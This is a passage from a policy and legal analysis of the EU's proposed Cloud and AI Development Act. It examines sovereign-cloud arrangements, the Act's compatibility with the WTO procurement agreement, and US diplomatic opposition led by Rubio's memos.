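The impact assessment also cites the planned takeover of Solvinity, a Dutch cloud provider, by the American company Kyndryl. Solvinity helps run the system that 16.5 million people use to prove their identity to the Dutch tax authority and other public bodies. The staff say that a foreign policy affecting Kyndryl could disrupt services for 90% of Dutch citizens. This scenario is hypothetical and assumes that the government could not move the system in time. The example does show that a public body that chooses a domestic provider can end up with a foreign-owned one.

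The risk is real but not unique to American law, since both American and EU measures have led to shutdowns. One shutdown followed the American order against Anthropic in June 2026. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

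### What the hyperscalers offer

The hyperscalers have responded with products they describe as sovereign. These differ a great deal in what they protect against.

| Arrangement | Foreign access to data | Foreign disruption | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| European subsidiary with local board and staff | Some protection | Some protection | The parent still owns the company and writes the software |
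| Encryption with keys held by the customer | Strong protection for stored data | None | Many services must decrypt data to use it |
| EU partner that approves engineers' access | Some protection | Little | The hyperscaler still runs the service |
| Software on the customer's own disconnected hardware | Strong protection | Strong protection at first | Updates, licences and replacement parts |
| Operation by an EU-controlled partner | Strong protection if the hyperscaler has no access | Strong protection at first | Updates, and the partner's own exposure to US law |

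AWS opened a separate European cloud in Germany in January 2026, with its own German company and staff who live in the EU. Local managers can refuse an improper instruction, and the parent company's engineers cannot quietly copy the data. But the parent can replace the managers and remains the legal owner. To reduce the risk of disruption, AWS promises its European staff access to a copy of the source code. Microsoft has promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to challenge in court any order to suspend European services. These copies are useful only if enough engineers outside the parent company can maintain the code.

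Encryption is a better answer to the access problem. AWS says that most of its services work with keys it cannot reach, and that its main computing system is designed so that its operators cannot see customers' data. An American court could then order AWS to hand over the files but would receive unreadable ones. This works well for backups and archives, but an email service that searches messages or an AI assistant that summarises them needs readable text. Special hardware can protect data even during processing, though Jongen and colleagues warn that their version does not suit every use. Encryption also does not protect against a shutdown, because a customer who holds the only key can still lose access to the files.

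Microsoft extended its offer in October 2026. *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an EU partner will oversee Microsoft engineers' access to customers' systems, and that customers can run Microsoft's AI and coding tools on their own hardware. *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow* (Singal, 2026) adds that the new tools can work without an outside connection. Nobody can remotely switch off a system that has no connection, so this is Microsoft's strongest answer to the risk of disruption. However, the customer has to buy and run the machines itself, which it had moved to the cloud to avoid.

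In France, hyperscalers have gone further and let European companies operate the service. S3NS, a Thales subsidiary, runs Google's technology, and Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's. If the hyperscaler has no remote access, it doesn't hold the data and can't stop the service immediately. But Thales and Capgemini both do substantial business in the United States, so American courts and sanctions could still put pressure on them.

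All these arrangements are vulnerable because they depend on a hyperscaler for software updates. If the US government banned the hyperscaler from supplying them, a partner's cloud would keep running, but it would receive no fixes for newly discovered security flaws. The danger would grow with each flaw, so a ministry could not stay on the cloud indefinitely, but it would probably have months, perhaps longer, to move to another service.

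### Whether to judge safeguards or ownership

The Commission dismisses such products in recital 48. That is fair for a wholly owned subsidiary with a European board, but too sweeping for encrypted archives, which a foreign court can do little with, and for clouds that an independent European company operates. The Commission seems to accept this in part, since a partner like S3NS could qualify for level 3.

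CMS proposes that the EU consider a provider's ownership but not let it decide the outcome. Auditors would give weight to the provider's encryption, control of keys, staff privileges, supply chain and recovery plans. The firm points out that Singapore, Australia and the United Kingdom assess cloud security without excluding providers by origin. That is true of the schemes it cites, but Australia also has a separate certification for data hosting, which reserves its top grade for providers that let the government set conditions on their ownership and control.

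The best argument for an ownership test is that safeguards are hard to verify continuously. An auditor may find in March that nobody can read the data, and an update in April may change that. If a secret order required the change, the provider could not warn anyone. Ownership changes less often and usually more publicly. But ownership is only a rough indicator of what a foreign government can do, because a European company may depend on the same foreign suppliers as its American competitor.

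Hardware is the clearest example. European clouds buy most of their AI chips from Nvidia, an American company. In January 2025 the US government adopted a rule that would have limited exports of advanced chips to 17 of the 27 EU countries, but it withdrew the rule in May, just before companies had to comply. Such limits would hurt both European and American-owned data centres in Europe. They would be less dangerous than a cloud shutdown because installed chips would keep running. American software is a more immediate problem, because a European provider that depends on VMware could lose its updates, just as S3NS could.

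EU governments can demand data too. The US Justice Department lists Belgium, Denmark, France, Ireland, Portugal and Spain among the countries whose authorities can compel companies to hand over data held abroad. Since 18 August 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence have also allowed investigators in one member state to send orders directly to providers in another. A Polish company that moves from Azure to a French cloud somewhat reduces its exposure to American investigators but increases its exposure to French ones.

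Public bodies, however, have more protection under the EU rules than under American law. The EU rules generally prevent a member state from ordering a provider to hand over data it holds for another member state's public authorities. A German ministry that uses a French cloud has that protection, but against an American order it would have to rely on comity or sovereign immunity. EU countries also share a court that can rule on their disputes. The protection is still far from complete, because the rules largely don't cover national intelligence services.

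The difference in risk between foreign-owned and European providers is therefore larger for disruption than for access. Encryption can protect an archive whoever owns the provider, so it is hard to justify excluding foreign-owned providers from storing archives because of the CLOUD Act alone. A police dispatch system has to work every minute. An American parent company that runs it could have to stop at once, while a European operator with licensed software could continue for a time. A test that measured how long each service could run safely without its foreign owner or supplier would capture this difference. It would also apply to European companies that resell American technology, which the control criterion treats leniently at level 3.

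## Whether the rules fit the EU's trade commitments

In the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA), the EU promised to treat suppliers from other members, including the United States, as well as its own. The Act's control criterion, under which an American cloud company can lose a European contract because of its ownership, almost certainly departs from that promise. Its legality under the GPA therefore depends on an exception for measures that protect public order. The exception could plausibly excuse levels 3 and 4 for sensitive public services, but it is a poor fit for the extra points for European technology.

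### Which contracts the EU has opened

The GPA binds only the WTO members that have joined it. WTO's *Adoption of the Results of the Negotiations under Article XXIV:7* (2012), which contains the current version of the agreement, lists the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Switzerland among the parties. Australia joined in 2019, and the United Kingdom has been a party in its own right since 2021. WTO Plurilaterals' *Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA)* lists China as still negotiating to join and India as an observer, so neither could invoke the agreement against the Act.

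Each party has a schedule of the buyers, services and contract values it opens. The EU's schedule covers central ministries, regional and local authorities, other bodies governed by public law, and many utilities. It includes "computer and related services", a category that the United Nations defined before commercial cloud computing existed. Data processing and storage fit easily into that category, and cloud software probably does too.

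For 2026 and 2027, the thresholds for services are €140,000 for central government, €216,000 for regional and local bodies, and €432,000 for utilities. Cloud contracts often have no fixed total price, because customers pay for what they use. If such a contract is also open-ended, the WTO's *Revised Agreement on Government Procurement* (2012) values it at 48 times the estimated monthly payment. A ministry would therefore reach the threshold at a little over €2,900 a month and a city council at €4,500. Most cloud contracts of any importance should reach these thresholds.

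The European Commission's *The EU Statistical Report for 2023-2024 on public procurement* (2026) puts the value of GPA-covered contracts at €664.3 billion in 2024, including €186.2 billion for services of all kinds. Regional and local bodies awarded 58% of the total. Some country-specific exceptions in the EU's schedule reduce American and Canadian suppliers' access to these bodies' contracts, so their treaty rights cover less than the full €664.3 billion.

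Among the EU's own institutions, the GPA covers only the European Council, the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service, according to the same report. The European Parliament could therefore exclude non-European cloud services from its purchases without breaching the agreement.

### What equal treatment requires

Article IV of the GPA requires each party to treat other parties' suppliers and services no less favourably than its own, a duty known as national treatment. It also protects foreign-owned subsidiaries by barring a party from treating one locally established supplier worse than another "on the basis of the degree of foreign affiliation or ownership".

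That wording describes the control criterion almost exactly. The table applies Article IV to the main provisions and leaves the exceptions aside.

| Provision | Relevant duty | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: establishment, servers and data in the EU | Equal treatment of suppliers from other parties | Probable breach for a company that serves customers from abroad |
| Levels 1 to 3: guarantee about foreign laws on software vulnerabilities | No worse treatment for foreign ownership | Breach, though a small burden for most companies |
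| Level 2: four proofs for foreign-controlled providers | No worse treatment for foreign ownership | Breach |
| Levels 3 and 4: exclusion for foreign control | No worse treatment for foreign ownership | Clear breach |
| Level 4: no foreign control of software | No discrimination against a local supplier for offering foreign goods or services | Probable breach |
| Article 18: exception for listed countries | Equal treatment among GPA parties | Breach if the EU lists some parties and not others |
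| Union added value | Ban on offsets | Clear breach |

The Commission might reply that a service whose owner must obey a foreign government is not comparable to one whose owner does not have to. This argument would have more support under the WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which requires equal treatment only for "like" services and suppliers. Article IV of the WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA) does not contain the word "like", and its rule on subsidiaries implies that foreign ownership alone does not justify treating them differently.

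The GPA also covers some of the Act's rules on subcontractors, because Article IV applies to a public buyer's instructions about how a supplier does its own purchasing. The Estonian software company that has to leave AWS to keep its court contracts could be an example.

The GPA defines an offset as any condition or undertaking that encourages local development, such as the use of domestic content. Buyers may not "seek, take account of, impose or enforce" one. An authority that awards points for processors made in the EU takes account of domestic content, even though the points are few and Article 32 calls them "ancillary". The agreement lets developing countries use price preferences and offsets for a transition period, but the negotiators did not extend this permission to the EU.

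Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) says public bodies would be "encouraged" to consider a provider's added value, but Article 32 provides that they "shall" include such criteria. In a dispute, a government can challenge a mandatory rule directly, without waiting for a buyer to apply it unfairly. Eubelius notes that the criteria would apply regardless of the contract's value, so the EU could keep them for contracts below the GPA thresholds without breaching the agreement.

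### The defence in recital 64

Recital 64 of the European Commission's proposal invokes Article III:2(a) of the GPA, which permits measures "necessary to protect public morals, order or safety". A WTO panel would still expect the EU to prove that the exception applies. No panel appears to have interpreted this provision, so rulings on a similar exception in the GATS are the best available guide.

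In *US – Gambling* (2005), Antigua challenged American bans on online betting. The WTO panel described public order as the preservation of a society's fundamental interests, as reflected in its public policy and law. To decide whether the bans were necessary, the Appellate Body considered how important the interest was, how much the bans helped protect it, and how far they restricted trade.

A measure is not necessary if a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available and would achieve the level of protection the defending country has chosen. Under *US – Gambling*, the complaining country has to name the alternative. The defending country can answer that the alternative would not achieve that level of protection or is not reasonably available, for example because it costs too much.

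The EU can probably show that a fundamental interest is at stake, because courts, hospitals and border controls depend on computing, and American sanctions law can force a parent company to stop supporting a customer. A footnote in the GATS requires a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat". The GPA has no such footnote, but a panel might well apply the same standard. The complainant would point out that no foreign government is known to have shut down a European public body's cloud. The EU could reply that a government may guard against a serious risk before it materialises.

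The EU would find it harder to dismiss alternatives, because the Act itself contains one. The US government would ask why the safeguards that qualify a foreign-controlled provider for level 2 are not enough at level 3. It could also cite the American FedRAMP programme, since foreign companies can qualify for its highest level of security, as Propp (2026) points out in *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act*. Kenneth Propp was legal counsellor at the US mission to the EU and now advises companies on transatlantic digital policy.

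The EU would answer that it accepts less risk for a police database than for a library catalogue. WTO law allows this. In *EC – Asbestos* (2001), the Appellate Body accepted that France could aim to halt the spread of asbestos-related health risks completely, even though controlled use would have restricted trade less. The EU could add that European governments also worry about foreign ownership outside procurement. According to Propp, the Dutch government has since blocked the American takeover of Solvinity, the identity-system provider, citing the CLOUD Act.

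That answer is stronger for services that must run without interruption than for encrypted archives. A panel might therefore allow the EU to exclude foreign-controlled providers from running a police dispatch system but not from storing archives. The Act allows governments to make this distinction by setting levels according to how each service could fail, but it does not require them to.

The Commission also stresses how few contracts the upper levels would affect. According to Propp, it estimates that about 70% of public data contracts would fall under level 1, 20% under level 2, less than 10% under level 3 and roughly 1% under level 4. These figures make the framework look proportionate as a whole, but they do not establish that each exclusion at levels 3 and 4 is necessary.

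#### A precedent involving foreign control

The EU has already lost a similar argument before a WTO panel. Its gas rules required pipeline operators under non-EU control, but not EU-controlled ones, to pass an assessment of risks to energy security. Russia challenged this in *EU – Energy Package*. In 2018 the panel accepted that energy security could be a matter of public order, but found that the EU had not justified the discrimination.

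The ruling is not binding, because the EU appealed and the Appellate Body stopped working before it could decide. The Act also explains the risk in more detail than the gas rules did. Even so, a complainant would surely cite the case first, because the gas rules only subjected foreign-controlled operators to an extra assessment, while levels 3 and 4 of the Act normally exclude foreign-controlled providers.

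#### Arbitrary discrimination

Article III:2 of the GPA does not protect even a necessary measure if it is applied as "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between Parties where the same conditions prevail", or as a disguised restriction on trade. The United States failed a similar test in *US – Gambling*. Its bans on remote gambling were necessary to protect public order and morals, but an American statute appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races.

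The Act has some gaps that resemble the horse-racing exception. For example, it allows American hardware at every level and American software up to level 3.

The defence may still hold despite these gaps. A parent company's power over its subsidiary differs from a supplier's power over its customer, and the Act does require European providers to separate themselves from their foreign subsidiaries. Propp thinks European companies that do business in the United States could also fail to meet the requirements. If auditors refused to recognise them for that reason, the EU could argue more convincingly that it applies the same standard to everyone.

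### Whether industrial aims spoil the defence

Article 1 of the proposal makes it easy to suspect protectionism. Its first general objective is the competitiveness and innovation capacity of Europe's cloud and AI industry. The second combines a better single market with resilience and strategic autonomy. Public order is not a general objective, but it appears in the list of measures that precedes them. The proposal's legal basis also includes Article 173(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which concerns industrial policy.

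A complainant could also quote other official documents. In its impact assessment, the European Commission criticizes the EU's lack of a framework for encouraging the uptake of European cloud and AI computing services. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks the quality of such assessments, and its opinion, *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), describes the main objective as closing the EU's gap in cloud and AI infrastructure.

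The proposal also interprets public order broadly. Recital 49 gives economic security risks as an example of a public order concern, and recital 50 includes monopoly pricing that harms public finances. A panel would probably not treat high prices, though a legitimate worry, as a threat to a fundamental interest of society. Competition law is also a more obvious remedy for them.

WTO tribunals do not require a law's only aim to be protecting an interest such as public morals or security. In *EC – Seal Products* (2014), the Appellate Body accepted that an EU ban protected public morals even though parts of it served other interests. It objected to the ban's exceptions because the EU had not shown how the resulting discrimination related to the moral concern. The Act's competitiveness objective is therefore unlikely to defeat the EU's defence by itself, but it becomes damaging where a restriction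 can be explained as industrial policy but not as a security measure.

Level 4 may be such a case for countries whose laws pose little danger. The EU could reply that laws can change faster than a ministry can replace its most sensitive systems, which is a fair point for defence but weaker for other uses. A complainant would also point to the commercial interests of European providers. Propp reports that OVHcloud has estimated it needs 15% of Europe's public procurement closed to foreign competition to reach a competitive scale. The estimate isn't evidence of the Commission's motives, but it would help illustrate who benefits.

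### Reciprocity and the exception for listed countries

Article 18 strengthens the public order defence in one respect, because a decision under it would examine the home country's actual laws. That is closer to what WTO tribunals expect. In *US – Shrimp* (1998), the Appellate Body criticised the United States for banning shrimp from countries that had not adopted essentially the same sea turtle protection programme as its own, without enough regard for conditions in each country.

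In that case, the United States had also negotiated seriously with some shrimp exporters but not others, which counted against it. The proposal's list of governments the Commission consulted does not include the United States. The list is only illustrative, but the EU's position would be stronger if it could show that it had made a comparable effort with Washington.

Article 18's two conditions on market access are much harder to defend. Article IV of the GPA requires equal treatment "immediately and unconditionally", so a party cannot make it depend on new concessions. The parties already agreed which contracts to open to each other when they negotiated their schedules. *The UK's Revised Coverage Schedule to the Agreement on Government Procurement* (UK government, 2021), for example, covers central government services contracts worth at least 130,000 special drawing rights, an international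 accounting unit. The EU's €140,000 threshold is the same amount in euros.

The EU cannot easily justify the market-access conditions on public order grounds either. In *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* (2007), Brazil had banned imports of retreaded tyres on health grounds but exempted its partners in the Mercosur trade bloc after losing a regional dispute. The Appellate Body held that the exemption was unjustifiable because the reason for it was unrelated to health. These conditions have the same flaw because they are unrelated to security.

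The Commission could solve this problem by deleting the two market-access conditions. Article 18 would still exclude countries whose laws are dangerous. The Commission would lose some bargaining power, but keeping the conditions might undermine the legal defence of the whole framework.

### How far public order covers level 1 and the award criteria

Level 1 applies to bodies whose activities, by the government's own assessment, do not contribute to preserving public order, so it is awkward to justify the requirement under a public order exception. Recital 64 argues that a common baseline reduces vulnerabilities across the public sector. This argument has some merit, because records from thousands of small bodies could together reveal a lot, and an attacker might use a poorly secured body to reach others. It would still be difficult to show that a town library must store its catalogue in the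 EU to protect society's fundamental interests.

The foreign hyperscalers already have European subsidiaries and data centres, so a dispute over the location rules would matter more to a Canadian or Australian company that has neither. Public bodies can already waive those rules, so also dropping the establishment requirement at level 1 would remove much of the trade problem with little loss of security.

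Propp thinks even the level 1 guarantee about software vulnerabilities may conflict with American law, and mentions the law on reporting cyber incidents. If he is right, American providers could not reach any level, and the economic stakes of a trade dispute would be far higher. He is probably too pessimistic, because the guarantee in the European Commission's Annex II concerns only unexploited flaws, and a cyber incident normally means that someone has already exploited one.

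The EU has almost no public order defence for the award criteria. The recital on Union added value does not mention public order, and a European-made server is not necessarily safer. The EU might argue that buying European hardware reduces dependence on imports. India made a comparable argument in *India – Solar Cells* (2016), when it invoked an exception for products in short supply to defend a requirement to use Indian-made cells. The Appellate Body rejected the defence because imports also counted as supply. That case concerned a different exception, but it shows that a general wish for domestic production may carry little weight.

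### Why the Commission did not rely on national security

Article III:1 of the GPA contains a separate exception for essential security interests. It covers the purchase of arms and "procurement indispensable for national security or for national defence purposes". A party may take any action that "it considers necessary", so it has much more freedom than under the public order exception. The security exception does not explicitly ban arbitrary discrimination.

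That freedom probably has limits. In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), a panel held that a government invoking the security exception in the WTO's goods agreement must act in good faith, and that its measures must have at least a plausible connection with its security interests. The United States rejects this kind of review and maintains that each country judges its own security, so it would find it awkward to challenge a European defence ministry on this point.

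The exception in Article III:1 suits level 4 systems for defence and intelligence. It is harder to apply to hospitals, schools or waste collection, which may explain why the Commission relied on public order to justify a framework that covers the whole public sector. If the public order defence failed, a member state could still rely on Article III:1 for a military contract, although the Act would be easier to defend if it separated military contracts from the rest.

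### Private buyers and the EU's other agreements

The national treatment rules of the GATS do not apply to governments' purchases for their own use. They would become central if the Commission used Article 31 to make banks or energy companies buy services at a certain level. The EU has made broad commitments on computer services under the GATS, which covers all WTO members, so China and India could also complain.

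In a GATS case, the EU would have one defence that the GPA does not offer, an exception for measures needed to enforce privacy laws. The exception could justify restrictions on access to personal data, but not the exclusion of a provider because of the risk of a shutdown.

The EU's agreements with the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada contain their own procurement obligations. The British and Japanese agreements incorporate most of the GPA's rules, and the Canadian one has a chapter modelled on them. Canada's schedule in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2016) opens central government services contracts from the same threshold as the GPA. All three have an exception for public order, so the legal argument would change little.

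The British agreement covers more than the GPA. *UK/EU TCA Annex 25* adds services such as telecommunications-related work and catering to the EU's GPA list. A separate rule extends equal treatment to British-owned companies established in the EU, even for contracts the GPA does not cover. A London company's Irish subsidiary could therefore object to a preference in a contract too small for the GPA to cover, while its American competitor could not.

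### What lawyers and trade monitors say

Commentators disagree about the charge of discrimination partly because they are discussing different parts of the Act. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* says the proposal takes a risk-based approach and does not exclude non-EU providers. This is accurate for level 1 and arguably level 2, but levels 3 and 4 plainly exclude some providers.

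Before the proposal appeared, Dirk Auer, the competition policy director of a think tank, objected that governments would be able to choose domestic firms over foreign competitors, as reported in ICLE's *Dirk Auer Quoted in Brussels Signal on EU Cloud Procurement Rules*. His description fits the added-value criteria well but does not address the security case for the assurance levels.

CCIA Europe's Daniel Friedlaender says that national governments could shut out vendors from "every major technology-producing nation outside the Union". That is correct for level 4, but treating all foreign countries alike avoids one legal problem, because the EU would not be favouring one GPA party over another. Article 18 is more generous, but it would favour some GPA parties over others.

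Propp believes the Commission designed the four levels partly to head off American objections, and he notes that they resemble FedRAMP. The resemblance may help politically, but it is a weak legal defence because the two systems differ on the control criterion at levels 3 and 4.

Global Trade Alert's *Commission proposes Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), an entry in a database that tracks trade policy, divides the proposal into four measures, which it classes as a local content incentive, an in-kind grant, a localisation rule for public procurement and a restriction on access to public procurement. It rates all four as likely rather than certainly harmful. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission submitted proposal for a Regulation establishing a framework of measures* (2026), an entry in a related database, lists a procurement preference margin.

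These ratings support the claim that the Act would treat foreign companies less favourably. They do not show that it would break the law, because a measure can harm foreign suppliers and still qualify for an exception. The label is also common, as Global Trade Alert counts more than 70,000 harmful measures worldwide.

### Who could bring a case

Only governments can bring WTO disputes, so Microsoft or Amazon would have to persuade the US government to bring one. The Act would have to become law before a government could bring a case. The two sides would then hold consultations, and the complainant could ask for a panel if those failed to settle the dispute. A panel could recommend that the EU change the rules, but companies would not receive compensation for contracts they had lost.

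The main obstacle is the next stage, the appeal. The Appellate Body has lacked enough members to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. A losing party can therefore prevent the panel's report from becoming binding by appealing it. If the United States won, the EU could do this, although it has criticised other countries for doing so.

Japan, Canada, Australia, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have better prospects of a binding decision, though the companies with most to lose are based elsewhere. These five governments and the EU have joined an interim arrangement that replaces appeals with arbitration. Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom could also use the arbitration procedures in their own agreements with the EU, which have no appeal stage. Some of the five may prefer to negotiate a place on the Article 18 list, since a lawsuit could harm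 those negotiations.

Even if the United States won a binding ruling, its leverage would be limited. A dispute under the GPA can justify retaliation only in procurement, for example by closing some American public contracts to European suppliers. WTO rules would not allow the United States to respond with tariffs on cars or wine, though it might threaten them anyway.

Companies can challenge an EU law more directly in European courts, but the GPA would be of little help there because the EU's Court of Justice normally refuses to annul EU laws for breaching WTO rules. An American company's Irish subsidiary would do better to rely on EU law, which treats it as an Irish company with a right to do business across the single market.

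In *Xella Magyarország* (2023), the Court applied that principle to a company ultimately owned outside the EU. Hungary had blocked the company's purchase of a quarry business to protect supplies of gravel, sand and clay. The Court ruled that Hungary had infringed the freedom of establishment, because securing those supplies locally was not a fundamental interest of society. Protecting cloud services for courts and hospitals is much easier to justify than protecting gravel supplies, and the Court gives the EU's legislators more discretion than a single government. Still, the judgment suggests that the Court would examine a broad claim of public order closely, and unlike the WTO, it can issue a final ruling.

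The EU could also change its commitments instead of defending a breach. The GPA lets a party withdraw a service from its schedule if it notifies the others and negotiates compensation. If they cannot agree, the other parties may withdraw equivalent access. That would make explicit what the EU gives up to protect European providers, and some European companies that sell to foreign governments would bear the loss.

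## The United States government's response and the trade talks

The US government has told its diplomats to oppose the Act, but does not appear to have opened a trade case over it or made it a formal subject of trade negotiations. Since June 2026, American officials have directed their harshest threats at other European measures, such as digital taxes and limits on SpaceX. Those threats give some idea of what the US might later do about the Act, and have probably made some European lawmakers more eager to pass it.

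### The order to defend the CLOUD Act

Reuters reported on 30 November 2026 that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had sent US diplomats a memo about the CLOUD Act a week earlier. The State Department has not published the memo and did not answer Reuters' questions. According to EconoTimes' *Reuters: Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections* (2026), Rubio told diplomats to contest foreign objections to the law and to raise the subject with their counterparts by 19 December. He cited the French cloud security certificate SecNumCloud, the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act and debates in Malaysia.

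The commercial reason for the order is access to public contracts. Rubio warned of rules and tenders that "block US companies from significant and growing market opportunities", as quoted in The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns as Rubio directs diplomats to defend* (2026). A Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *反擊數位主權限制 美國務卿下令外交官捍衛雲端法案* (2026), adds that diplomats must take up procurement rules that restrict American companies and report back on the results. Kasanmascheff's *Marco Rubio Tells Diplomats to Push for US Cloud Firms’ Access* (2026) presents the memo as a push for access to public contracts. That describes the aim fairly, although the published extracts contain no request for a particular change to the Act.

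Rubio gave the diplomats three arguments, one of which is that American law has safeguards, including Justice Department oversight and the right to go to court. Those safeguards apply in criminal investigations, but the CLOUD Act's procedure for conflicts with foreign law does not yet cover the EU, and the argument leaves out intelligence surveillance.

Rubio also argued that many other countries can demand data held abroad. Several EU members can, but EU rules generally protect one member state's government data from another's orders, and American law offers the EU no equivalent protection.

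Finally, he argued that nobody should equate the CLOUD Act with China's data laws, which he said compel companies to hand over data without due process or a right of appeal. This is the best of his three arguments as a criticism of the EU's Act. Article 18 could distinguish between the United States and China at level 3, but level 4 would exclude providers controlled from either country.

None of the three arguments deals with disruption, the concern that a US president could order a company to stop serving a European customer. Even a complete defence of the CLOUD Act would not rule that out. Rubio had tried to answer the concern in July.

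### The earlier instructions

The memo is at least the fourth directive in about a year in which Rubio has defended American technology companies against foreign regulation, according to The News International. Published accounts of the earlier three do not mention the Act by name, and two of those directives predate the proposal.

| Date | What diplomats had to oppose | Connection with the Act |
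|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | The Digital Services Act, an EU law on illegal content and online platforms | None |
| 18 February 2026 | Data localisation and limits on cross-border data flows | Rules that keep customers' data in the EU |
| 16 July 2026 | Talk of an American "kill switch" and "digital sovereignty" measures | Risk of disruption and market access |
| 23 November 2026 | Objections to the CLOUD Act | Names the Act |

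In the February cable, Rubio argued that data sovereignty measures would raise costs and cybersecurity risks and limit AI and cloud services. PYMNTS quotes him as calling for "a more assertive international data policy". CP24's *US orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026) reports that diplomats had to track proposals that would restrict data flows. They also had to promote the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum, which the United States, Canada, Japan and other countries set up in 2022. The forum's certificates cover how companies handle personal data. They might reassure a customer who worries that a provider is careless, but they cannot exempt the provider from government orders. Reuters reporters Satter and Alper wrote that the Commission's Washington office did not respond to a request for comment on the cable.

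The July cable followed a US government order of 12 June that led Anthropic to suspend two AI models worldwide. The government lifted the ban later that month. A Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back on American tech*, quotes the cable: "There is no government 'magic button.'" Diplomats were to explain that neither pausing narrow uses of a technology nor testing it for 30 days before release was a kill switch.

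This is accurate if a kill switch means a technical device in every American product, but it is much less reassuring about legal power. The June order had the same effect as a kill switch for a customer in Munich, at least for a few weeks.

The cable also defined digital sovereignty broadly enough to include limits on market access, localisation requirements, network usage fees and local rules on content moderation. That may be useful for a diplomat who has to oppose all of them, but it obscures the security argument for the Act, because rules about removing illegal posts don't affect whether a court's computers would keep working under American sanctions.

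### What officials have said about other European rules

When asked about the July cable, the State Department pointed to an editorial by Jacob Helberg, its under secretary for economic affairs. Helberg criticised "autarkist measures" meant to replace American technology with domestic AI and called the trend "backward and counterproductive". His criticism could apply to the points for European hardware and software in Article 32. It applies less well to the assurance levels, since even level 3 allows American software run by a European operator.

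Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, was much blunter in October. Meduza's *US threatens Europe with ‘devastating’ retaliation if EU restricts SpaceX’s access* (2026) reports that he told the Financial Times that European companies would face "devastating" retaliation if Brussels restricted American competitors' access to parts of the European market. The dispute concerned SpaceX, but the complaint was the same as the one about levels 3 and 4, so the US mission is unlikely to take a milder view of the Act.

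In July 2026, members of Congress wrote to President Trump urging him to open a trade investigation into two other EU laws, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the latter a competition law for the largest platforms (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). They said the two laws fell disproportionately on Apple, Google, Meta and Amazon, which the Commission denies.

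In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether AWS and Azure should have to follow the Digital Markets Act's rules for "gatekeepers", and Euronews' *Brussels tightens rules on US cloud providers in tech sovereignty push* (2026) covered a further step in June 2026. An American trade case about the Digital Markets Act could therefore concern cloud companies without involving the Cloud and AI Development Act. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* covers Trump's threat against goods from EU countries that plan new digital services taxes, which is even less connected to the Cloud and AI Development Act.

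On 20 November 2026 Trump vowed to tax American companies that build data centres in other countries, though Hindustan Times' *Rubio tells diplomats to defend law that lets US access American tech* (2026) notes that he did not explain how or under what authority. The Act would require a provider to keep its infrastructure in the EU even at level 1. A hyperscaler might then pay an American tax for building data centres that European law required, which would give it grounds to object to both governments.

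Criticism of the Act itself has come mainly from business. Two weeks after the proposal, the US Chamber of Commerce, a private lobby group, warned in *Europe's Tech Sovereignty Gamble* (Heiber, Torres and Bradley, 2026) that the Act could sideline trusted American partners, raise costs and weaken resilience. A month later, Heiber (2026) complained in *Sovereignty Shouldn't Mean Exclusion* that Europe was excluding American firms from "sensitive cloud work". That description is more careful than CCIA Europe's "market shutdown", because the exclusions apply only at the upper levels. Rubio's November memo makes a similar commercial complaint, but this does not prove that the companies wrote his arguments.

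### What the 2025 trade framework covers

The Trump administration set out its general policy long before the Commission published the Act. On 21 February 2025, Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations that discriminate against American companies or transfer wealth to a government's favoured domestic firms. The memorandum mentioned limits on cross-border data flows, and in an accompanying fact sheet the administration promised to scrutinise the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. The European Parliamentary Research Service links to that fact sheet as evidence of growing American pressure on the EU to weaken its digital rules. The memorandum did not discuss sovereign clouds, but a rule meant to raise European providers' market share fits its description of regulations that benefit favoured domestic firms fairly well.

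The US Trade Representative, the president's chief trade negotiator, objected to European ownership tests for cloud providers before the Act existed. Its annual report on foreign trade barriers for 2025 listed both the French certificate and the ownership requirements that had been under discussion for the EU's own certification scheme.

In August 2025 the EU and the United States issued a joint statement on trade. The United States agreed to cap tariffs on most European goods at 15%, and the EU promised to remove its tariffs on American industrial goods. The two sides also committed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU's only specific concession on such barriers was a promise not to adopt network usage fees, which would have made large websites pay telecommunications operators for carrying their traffic.

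The statement has no commitment to keep public cloud contracts open. It mentions reciprocity in public procurement, but as a problem the two sides would tackle together in dealing with other countries. The EU also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. The Act's plan to triple data centre capacity would help with that purchase, but Article 32's preference for European hardware works slightly against it.

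American negotiators could argue that the Act is an unjustified digital barrier and so breaks the spirit of the deal. The Commission would answer that a measure to protect public order is justified. The deal does not define "unjustified", so its text cannot settle the disagreement. The deal is also a political statement rather than a binding treaty, and when it was agreed, the Commission maintained that EU digital legislation was not part of it.

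The framework therefore gives Washington a way to raise the Act, but no public evidence shows that negotiators have put it on a formal agenda. Rubio's instruction concerns diplomatic conversations. Ongoing EU-US talks on electronic evidence are closer to the subject, but an agreement would not change the control criterion.

### How Section 301 works

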